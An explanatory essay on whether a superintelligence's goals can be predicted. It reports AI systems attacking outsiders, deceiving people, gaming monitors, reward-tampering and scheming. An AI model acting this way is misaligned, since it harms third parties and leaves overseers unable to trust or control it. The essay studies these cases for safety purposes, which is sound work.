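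David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal fits Hume's view but does not depend on it. Even if Parfit was right that some preferences are irrational, such as a man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, that man could still be excellent at planning. An AI might likewise lack whatever faculty it needs to appreciate moral truth and still be extremely capable, and its goals would matter because of that capability.

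According to Häggström, moral convergence would require that an objectively true morality exists (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it (which he calls moral cognitivism), and that any such agent that knows it will act on it (moral internalism). In a 2009 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and Chalmers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Häggström's version of internalism is also unusually demanding, because it must hold for every sufficiently intelligent machine. He doubts that all three conditions hold but thinks nobody should give the combination a probability of zero.

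Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's changing goals could be pictured as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but in only one place if moral convergence is true. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle in a moderate number of places. Developers would then have less choice about the final goal than under orthogonality, but they would only need to start the AI close enough to a good one.

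Even if moral convergence were certain, people would not know what the superintelligence would do, or even whether humans would survive, because they disagree about what is right. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all available matter into whatever structure produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that structure, so it would convert them too.

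### Would very different agents want the same things?

Instrumental convergence is meant to tell people something about a superintelligence even if they don't know its final goal. Bostrom's list of convergent goals is self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue these goals without feeling them as urges. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost anything else they want.

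Even an AI with a modest goal can seek large amounts of resources. If it wanted exactly 32 paperclips, it might make them and then go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but an AI that cared about nothing else would have no better use for the resources. Similarly, a superintelligence that cared about only one planet could use matter from distant stars to build computers and defences for it. This partly answers the objection that Bostrom's colonisation wave requires some use for distant matter.

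J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the argument confuses what would be useful to have with what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he values his time more than the money, so he is not trying to become one. An AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

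To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He uses decision theory to calculate which choices she would probably make. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so the thesis has no support in the simplest case.

However, Gallow finds three biases in more complicated choices. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance, though here he makes an additional assumption about how the desires are distributed. The second is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between outcomes a and b, and could first change her desires so that she would certainly choose a. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever she now prefers of "a with my old desires" and "b with my old desires". If she changes them, she gets "a with new desires". If her liking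 for each of these three outcomes is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose someone shows Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If how much she likes each one is random, the first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being her favourite, so she will wait nine times out of ten. This bias differs from a desire to survive, because it would make her more likely to play Russian roulette if surviving the round led to further choices and the safe option ended the game. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence is "mostly false", with some grains of truth.

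Gallow's assumption of random desires represents complete ignorance of what an AI wants, but people know at least something about what a real AI is likely to want. He acknowledges that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it than to have some other desire. But developers also want AI for long and difficult projects, such as running a company, where money, information and time are useful at almost every step. An AI with goals of this kind would probably have stronger reasons to gather resources than one with random desires.

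Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He defines having more power as having a wider range of possible results to choose from, and proves that, in several senses, random agents tend to prefer more of it. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will prefer.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves equal chances of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible should take the first option and rule out the terrible outcome, since the second leaves a one-in-six chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a half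 chance of success instead of a third. Neither option simply gives more power, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal cannot tell which it will choose.

The problem disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes, because no goal is better served by having less. According to Tarsney, convergence is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of an agent with a good chance of near-total control than to that of an agent with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and uses up resources. This may be little comfort, since the prediction that an agent will seek power is most reliable in the case where people would most want it to be wrong.

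Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if AI systems tended to seek power, this would not show that they will disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. To predict catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it.

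Thorstad is right that the usual arguments leave this gap, but his example also shows that filling it requires knowing something about an AI's final goals. He refrains from robbing banks because robbery conflicts with his own final goals. Instrumental convergence was supposed to avoid the question of whether an AI would have such goals. It can suggest what an AI might be tempted to do, but it isn't enough to predict whether the AI would do it.

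### Would it keep the goals it started with?

Gallow's second bias supports an older argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves and collects books. If an arsonist changed its goals to make it enjoy burning books, its future self would destroy everything it now cares about. The agent judges this future by its present goals, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to almost any final goal that extends into the future.

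If the argument is correct, a superintelligence's goals would be easier to foresee, because it would work to keep the ones it started with. Early mistakes would also be harder to fix, because an AI with the wrong goal would have the same reason to resist correction.

Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its agreements, so that others could inspect its goals and trust it. It might want to become compassionate for its own sake. It might also delete a complicated part of its goals that took a lot of resources to store and would almost never affect its decisions. People also sometimes change their goals knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

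Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but deny that an agent is irrational if it gives the goal up. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but does not press the button, and on the second day she stops. She seems never to have acted against a goal she had, because she was working towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

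A critic discussing the paper on LessWrong replied that such a moment occurs when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, but she knowingly makes sure that it won't be. The disagreement depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Marian should press the button if she judges tomorrow by what she wants today, but she has no reason to if she judges it by what she will want tomorrow, since she won't mind an unpainted wall then.

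Another commenter pointed out that agents of the second kind would want to replace their goals with very easy ones, because they would then score perfectly at every later moment. Such an AI might not be much use, so developers would have some reason to avoid building one. But rationality alone does not determine how an AI evaluates its future. Omohundro's argument works for agents that judge the future by their present goals, and people would need evidence about a particular AI to know whether it is one of them.

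### Goals whose concepts break down

An agent determined to keep its goal may still no longer know what the goal means. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things it believes the world consists of. If the agent defines its goal in terms of those things and then learns that the world consists of something else, it has to decide how the old goal applies.

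Suppose engineers build a machine to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The machine's first model of the world treats carbon atoms as having no internal parts. It then discovers that they have nuclei, with six protons but varying numbers of neutrons. Carbon with eight neutrons is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The definition doesn't mention neutrons, so the machine can't use it to decide whether this form of carbon counts. A jeweller could decide by thinking about what people want diamonds for, but the machine was given only the definition.

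Human values raise harder cases. Suppose an AI aims to make as many people as possible happy, and it learns to run human minds on computers. If it runs the same happy mind on two machines, it might count one happy person or two. If it counts two, the easiest way to achieve its goal may be to copy one happy person billions of times. People have never had to decide how to count copies, so their concept of a person may not settle the question. Their descendants or their AI would have to extend the concept, and nobody can look up the result beforehand.

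After several such changes, a superintelligence's goal might involve concepts that no human has. Gallow allows that Sia might want something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". The goal would still not be completely hidden, because a goal stored in a computer has an exact description in numbers, which people could read without understanding. They might also find a rough description that works most of the time, much as people knew that animals look for food long before anyone had the concept of a calorie.

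However, a rough description of an AI's goals could fail in new situations. "It wants something like human happiness" might be true of an AI that wants to help people flourish and of one that wants to fill the universe with a simple chemical reaction resembling pleasure. People would discover the difference only when one of them had enough power to pursue its goal.

### Can an AI trust its successor?

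By Vinge's principle, an agent that designs a smarter successor cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, just as humans cannot predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. The agent therefore cannot approve the design by checking every future action, and has to reason about the successor in general terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper. If an AI cannot do it reliably, its goals could change over a series of redesigns even if every system in the series tried to preserve them.

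Mathematical proof seems the safest basis for such trust, but an agent that relies on it runs into what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

1. A parent AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, called T.
2. It designs a successor that is better at finding proofs but follows the same rule and also uses T.
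3. The parent cannot list the successor's future actions, so it tries a general argument. The successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and therefore everything it does will be safe.
4. To complete this argument, the parent must prove, using T, that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
5. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T can already prove S itself.
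6. So if the parent could complete step 4 for every action, it could prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones. If T is reliable, the parent cannot complete step 4.

A special case makes Löb's theorem easier to understand. Let S be the statement "0 = 1", which T can disprove. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

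The parent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, which T can prove reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before, which makes this approach poorly suited to an intelligence explosion.

Researchers have found partial solutions. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. A reasoner that uses it can learn to trust its own future judgements to a large extent. People similarly rely on arithmetic without having proved its consistency from within arithmetic. The Löbian obstacle therefore limits what an idealised agent can be certain of, but does not show that real systems would lose their goals.

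In practice, an AI that created its successor by training a neural network would face the same uncertainty about the result as its own developers did. It would have better tools, but the network might be harder to understand. An AI that cared about its goals and was unsure that training would preserve them might refuse to build a successor, like the selfish machine that Good imagined in 1962. An intelligence explosion would then have to wait until AI had solved its own alignment problem, or it would proceed through systems that did not care whether their successors shared their goals.

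### The argument from evolution

This leaves open how well the original goal would match what the developers intended. Thorstad distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as in Stuart Russell's story of a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Or they may reward the right thing but the system may learn the wrong goal, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake.

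Yudkowsky and Soares think the second kind of failure is the normal result of training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they support this by comparing training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured only genes that left more copies of themselves. Yet few people have ever wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible. People want things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sweet food and sex.

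For our ancestors, the difference between what they wanted and what evolution had selected for hardly mattered. Sweet food was usually ripe fruit or honey, which supplied energy, and sex often led to children. People later became clever enough to separate the two. They invented sucralose, which tastes much sweeter than sugar but supplies almost no energy, and contraception, which allows sex without children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to develop in the same way. They think training will reward helpful behaviour, the AI will come to want various things that went along with reward during training, and once it has enough power, it will pursue those things in forms that nobody intended or foresaw.

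The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a powerful selection process can produce an intelligent agent that does not share the process's "goal". It is weaker evidence that the agent's goals are unknowable. Someone who studied early humans closely could have learned that they liked sweetness itself, and predicted that they would enjoy a calorie-free sweetener if they ever learned to make one. The observer could not have foreseen the chemical formula of sucralose, but the formula is only a means of getting sweetness. To predict the goal, the observer needed to know what people actually liked, as opposed to what evolution had selected for. AI developers have a similar task, though it would be much harder if an AI had thousands of such likings or concealed them.

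Another reply is that evolution is a poor model of training. Evolution had no intentions and could not notice a mistake. It also acted on genes, which only set up a brain that then learned for itself, whereas developers adjust the trained network directly. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, emphasised this difference in a 2023 essay. Developers can also test a model in new situations and train it further if they dislike the result. However, they still mostly reward behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation they think to test.

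Thorstad adds that the clearest examples of wrong lessons come from very simple systems. An agent that has seen only keys and chests can easily confuse the two, but a language model has been trained on text about nearly every human concern and can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. Broad training does make crude misunderstandings less likely, but an AI could still understand what its developers wanted without adopting it as a goal. People similarly understand that evolution selected them for reproduction, and they still use contraception.

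The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders select deliberately for the traits they want. He thinks that if someone had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have those traits across the range of present human behaviour. Dog breeders have had considerable success in selecting for such traits. But dogs have never become more intelligent than their owners, so we don't know whether their loyalty would survive that change.

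## What today's AI systems show about foreseeing goals

Today's language models are the best place to check how well people foresee the dispositions that training produces, because developers can change one thing in a model's training, test the result within days and try again. Dog breeders have to wait a generation to see the result of a choice. If developers are often wrong about models that they can still examine and correct, they will probably do no better with a superintelligence. A good record with today's models would be weaker evidence that they could foresee a superintelligence's goals, because their methods might stop working on a more capable system.

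### Harmful answers from lessons in code

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The exchanges contained nothing about ethics or how AI should treat people. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20% of its answers were harmful. In some it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it encouraged users to hurt themselves. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

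*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. The educational control is more informative because the assistant's code was the same, but the user explained that they needed flawed code for a class. Flawed code alone therefore did not cause the harmful answers. The effect depended on whether the assistant was deceiving someone, and the model generalized from that deception to subjects unrelated to programming.

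Before publishing, Betley's team asked other experts what they expected, and the result was highly unexpected, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. The survey is valuable because the effect is easy to explain afterwards, which can make it seem predictable. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can imitate many sorts of character, and imitating a malicious one is a simple way to produce flawed code without a warning. Researchers soon found support for this explanation when they compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified patterns that correspond to "misaligned personas". The strongest of these patterns can be used to predict whether a model will show the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples removed the effect.

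A commenter on LessWrong, replying to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, argues that the high figures depend on hand-picked questions, or on asking for answers in a format that resembles code. In cleaner tests on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, only 4–6% of answers were harmful. GPT-4o's rate was also only about 6% on a wider set of questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. This is a fair criticism of the 20% figure. But *Model Organisms* used new training sets, such as bad medical advice, and got harmful answers up to about 40% of the time. It also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. The experts' mistake was about whether training on programming tasks would have this effect at all, and even a 6% rate is too high for a product with a billion users.

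Training data can look harmless and still teach a model harmful conduct, so developers who inspect the data and find nothing wrong have only limited evidence of how the model will behave. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned. The data also had to pass an automated monitor similar to those the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude, the monitor is only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models, so the experiment does not show that such data turns up by accident.

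### An attack on a stranger's software

Unlike Betley's team, Anthropic did not intend to train its model, Claude Mythos 5, on bad examples. A month after the model's release in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 and several other models a hacking exercise. They had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

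In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that the simulated network might install, and chose a project whose maintainer had no connection with the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 then submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 posted reassurances from a fake account, called the problem an "honest mistake", and tried to put the malicious code back while appearing to remove it. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no real harm.

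During the run, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" that belonged to the exercise. If it sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, it was mistaken about a fact, and better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the attack, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate replays, they asked it directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

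With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its conduct did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of those that began in the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real. The questions and the continuations were separate replays, so the figures do not mean that the model acknowledged the harm each time and then went ahead.

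When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays. Facts about the victim had no measurable effect. This pattern suggests a disposition to finish the task by any route that nobody has forbidden, with little independent concern for people outside it. But even prohibitions were unreliable. In some of the original exercises, AISI had mistakenly forbidden the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs.

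The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the dates on the site were in 2026, which was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". The reasoning may not have caused the attacks, since the model might have produced it to justify a plan it was already following. Either way, the reasoning could easily mislead someone who read it to find out what the model was going to do and why. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor for reviewing transcripts would probably have missed the behaviour for this reason.

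AISI also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks are. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
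| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, the two models at the bottom, have the same score but probably different dispositions. If the obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5 might attack, while Opus 5.5 might still refuse. Someone who saw only the scores would make the same prediction about both. Their stated reasons help to distinguish them if those reasons are accurate, but Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt that stated reasons always are. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it concluded that the simulator was giving it made-up results.

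Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did much better. Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but AISI points out that these models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently when it sees no sign of one, so the real improvement could be smaller than the difference in scores.

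The Record quotes AISI, which designed the exercise, as saying that the agents' activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. An earlier Anthropic risk report described a related model, Mythos Preview, as apparently the company's best-aligned release so far, but warned that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. These judgements are compatible. People who knew the models could predict that one of them might exceed its limits to finish a task, but they did not predict fake accounts and a sustained campaign of deception against a stranger.

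### Forecasts of what AI will want

A few researchers have tried to predict the goals of future systems more systematically. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. An accompanying essay lists goals such systems might have. The table gives these goals, using a company's research AI as an illustration.

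| Candidate goal | How training could produce it | What the research AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| The written specification | The AI takes on the developer's written rules as its own. | It follows the rules even where their wording is careless. |
| What the developers intended | The AI learns the purpose behind the rules. | It departs from a careless rule as its author would have wished. |
| An unintended version of either | The AI learns a reading that fits every training example but differs elsewhere. | It never states a falsehood, but misleads people with selected truths. |
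| Reward | High scores reinforce whatever led to them, so the AI comes to want the score. | It tampers with the scoring program if it can. |
| Proxies and convergent instrumental goals | The AI comes to want things that usually led to high scores. | It wants finished tasks, knowledge or computing power for their own sake. |
| Something else | The AI picks up a goal from human writing or from its own reflection. | It acts like a character from fiction, or adopts a moral theory. |

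A real system could combine several of these. For example, it might pursue finished tasks most of the time and follow the written rules only when a rule obviously applies. In the scenario, the dangerous AI likes to succeed at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint, much as a ruthless company treats regulations. This resembles what Mythos 5 did 15 months later. The resemblance is some evidence of foresight, since the scenario could have described a different failure. But the essay expressed great uncertainty about which candidate would win, and a list that ends with "something else" cannot turn out to be wrong. Testers can still use the list to decide what to look for, such as situations in which a system can score well without doing what its developers intended.

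In December 2025, Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a way to choose among the candidates. His behavioural selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, parts of its internal machinery that influence what it does. A motive is one kind of pattern. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to high scores and weakens those that lead to low ones. To predict an AI's motives, one therefore asks which motives would have led to the behaviour that training selected.

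Suppose a coding model contains two patterns, one that aims to write good code and one that aims to pass the tests. In 5% of tasks, the test is faulty and passes only code that cheats, so the first pattern succeeds 95% of the time and the second always succeeds. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its success. If the test-passing pattern starts with 1% of the influence, then after 100 rounds its influence relative to the other pattern has grown by a factor of (1/0.95)^100, or about 169, giving it about 63% of the total. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a small, steady flaw in the scoring can push out the motive the developers wanted.

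Mallen's model can show that a motive is unlikely because training would penalise it, but it often leaves several very different motives possible. Mallen identifies three sorts that would all score as well as possible. A reward-seeker wants the score. A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and scores well so that training will preserve it and give it influence later. The third sort is a combination of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three behave identically in training, so selection cannot separate them. To choose between them, a forecaster has to judge which is simplest for training to find, or closest to what the AI learned from human writing, and there is much less evidence about that.

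AISI's explanation of Mythos 5 has this form. If the model concludes that a target is simulated, it can carry on, complete more tasks and earn more reward. Training may therefore have strengthened a habit of reaching convenient conclusions, whether or not they were true. Järviniemi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because they do not know the details of how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic knows those details and could test the hypothesis by retraining the model without tasks that reward such conclusions.

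### Is "goal" the right word?

Kokotajlo's list assumes that an AI will have goals at all. If a model's choices depended mainly on the wording of a request, or varied at random, there would be no stable goal to foresee. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for stability in 2025, in a paper about what they call utility engineering. They gave language models pairs of possible outcomes from a list of 500, concerning such things as money, human lives and the model's own future, and asked which outcome of each pair they preferred. They then checked whether a single scale could account for the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average value μ and an amount of random variation σ, and the chance that the model prefers A to B is

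P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ turns the difference in value into a probability using the bell curve. If every outcome has the same variation, and the model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it should pick A over C about 99.5% of the time. A model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would not fit any such scale.

More capable models fitted the scale better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of such a circle fell below 1%. Some of the preferences would have embarrassed the models' developers. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Anyone at OpenAI is very unlikely to have chosen this ranking. The researchers discovered it only by asking the model many questions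 and inferring the ranking from its answers.

These results are good evidence that models' answers have a consistent structure, but weaker evidence about their goals, because a model gives up nothing in a forced choice between two descriptions and the choice leads to no action. A model's actions can also contradict its answers. Mythos 5 consistently answered that attacking a real person would be harmful and then attacked, so a scale of values built from its answers would have predicted the opposite of what it did.

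Alexander Hägele and colleagues found a less orderly picture in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over the attempts, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. An AI that efficiently pursued the wrong goal would make the same kind of mistake every time, so its errors would be mostly bias. Errors would be mostly variance if the AI were simply a mess, because it would fail differently each time. The paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

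Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of an unintended goal.

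This is a share of the errors, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose an archer's arrows land on average 3 centimetres from the centre of the target, with a scatter of 4 centimetres around that average. The total squared error is 9 + 16 = 25, and variance makes up 64% of it. After practice, the average miss is 1 centimetre and the scatter is 3, so the total is 1 + 9 = 10 and variance makes up 90%. The archer has become less coherent by this measure, even though the archer's aim has improved. An agent can therefore become more incoherent while becoming more capable and achieving its goals more often. The models in the study are also from 2025, and today's models can work steadily on a single task for far longer.

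Mythos 5's attacks look like bias in this sense rather than random error, because it made the same choice in all 25 replays. But it was pursuing the task that AISI had given it. The replays show persistence within one exercise, but no sign of an aim that the model carried from one exercise to the next. "Goal" is a reasonable word for what guides a current model during a task. There is less evidence for a final goal in Bostrom's sense, one that would explain its conduct everywhere. A forecaster can still predict the behaviour of a system without such a goal, but has to do so situation by situation, because its conduct in one may not carry over to another.

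### What would carry over to a superintelligence

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models, and in October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of the latest one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They call the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions.

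METR's main reason for reassurance would not apply to a superintelligence, but the gaps in people's knowledge would remain. Training on harmless-looking data could still have unpredicted effects, and different motives could still produce identical behaviour. Tests might become less informative, because newer models seem to be better at recognising them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suspected that its surroundings were simulated more often than GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-6 Astra suspected it more often still.

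People discovered every surprise in this section because they could observe the systems involved. Betley's team could question its model for as long as it liked. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems and contained the incident within about an hour. Even so, people miss things. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses a fourth, which happened in January but was found only in August because the first search had left out a set of transcripts. The model in that case had not tried to evade the search. A superintelligence that tried to conceal its actions would be much harder to investigate.

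Testing also helps most with failures that somebody has already thought to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery, and the best methods the systems found reduced all ten significantly. That is encouraging, and more capable AI might do better still, but public benchmarks already existed for those problems. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, which is the question that matters most here. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has improved the models or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

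Developers could still learn a lot about a superintelligence from its predecessors if dispositions changed slowly from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dispositions "might change suddenly with scale". AISI's exercises suggest that they can change suddenly even without a large change in scale. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its immediate successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. This was an improvement, if it was real and not just a sign that the newer model had recognised the test. An equally large change for the worse would be just as hard to predict from the previous version.

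## Does unpredictability justify caution?

Slowing down looks sensible if the next system could turn out much worse than the last and nobody could tell in advance. At least three different arguments lead from "we can't predict it" to "we should be careful", and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

- Burden of proof. Nobody can show that a system is safe without predicting what it will do, and people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do. Nobody should build something that could cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it is safe. So nobody should build a superintelligence yet.
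- Waiting. Creating a superintelligence may be irreversible, while people can reverse a decision to wait. If they wait, they will learn more about whether it would be safe, and what they learn will be worth more than the delay costs. So they should wait.
- Bad goals. Most of the goals that a superintelligence could have would be bad for humans, and developers cannot reliably give it one of the exceptions. It would be powerful enough to get what it wanted. So creating one would probably end in disaster.

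The arguments also support different policies. The burden-of-proof argument supports a ban until someone produces the evidence. The waiting argument supports a delay whose length depends on how fast people learn. Under the bad-goals argument, a delay helps only if developers use it to find a reliable way to choose an AI's goals.

### The burden of proof

The burden-of-proof argument, as stated, wrongly assumes that developers would have to foresee everything a superintelligence did. They would only have to rule out catastrophic actions. Similarly, nobody can predict Deep Blue's bishop moves, but anyone who has checked its code can show that they will all be legal. The argument still holds with this correction, because developers can't currently rule out catastrophic actions either. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment even in the models of July 2026.

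The argument also relies on a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Regulators apply a similar rule to medicines, where a company has to show that a new drug is safe enough and the regulator doesn't have to show that it is dangerous. Most software reaches the public without any such proof. The rule makes most sense when the possible harm is permanent and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, as it would with superintelligence. But demanding proof can also do harm. If a regulator holds back a good drug for five years, some patients die who would have lived, though nobody can identify them. The rule alone doesn't settle how much proof to demand, because that depends on the possible harm from both going ahead and waiting.

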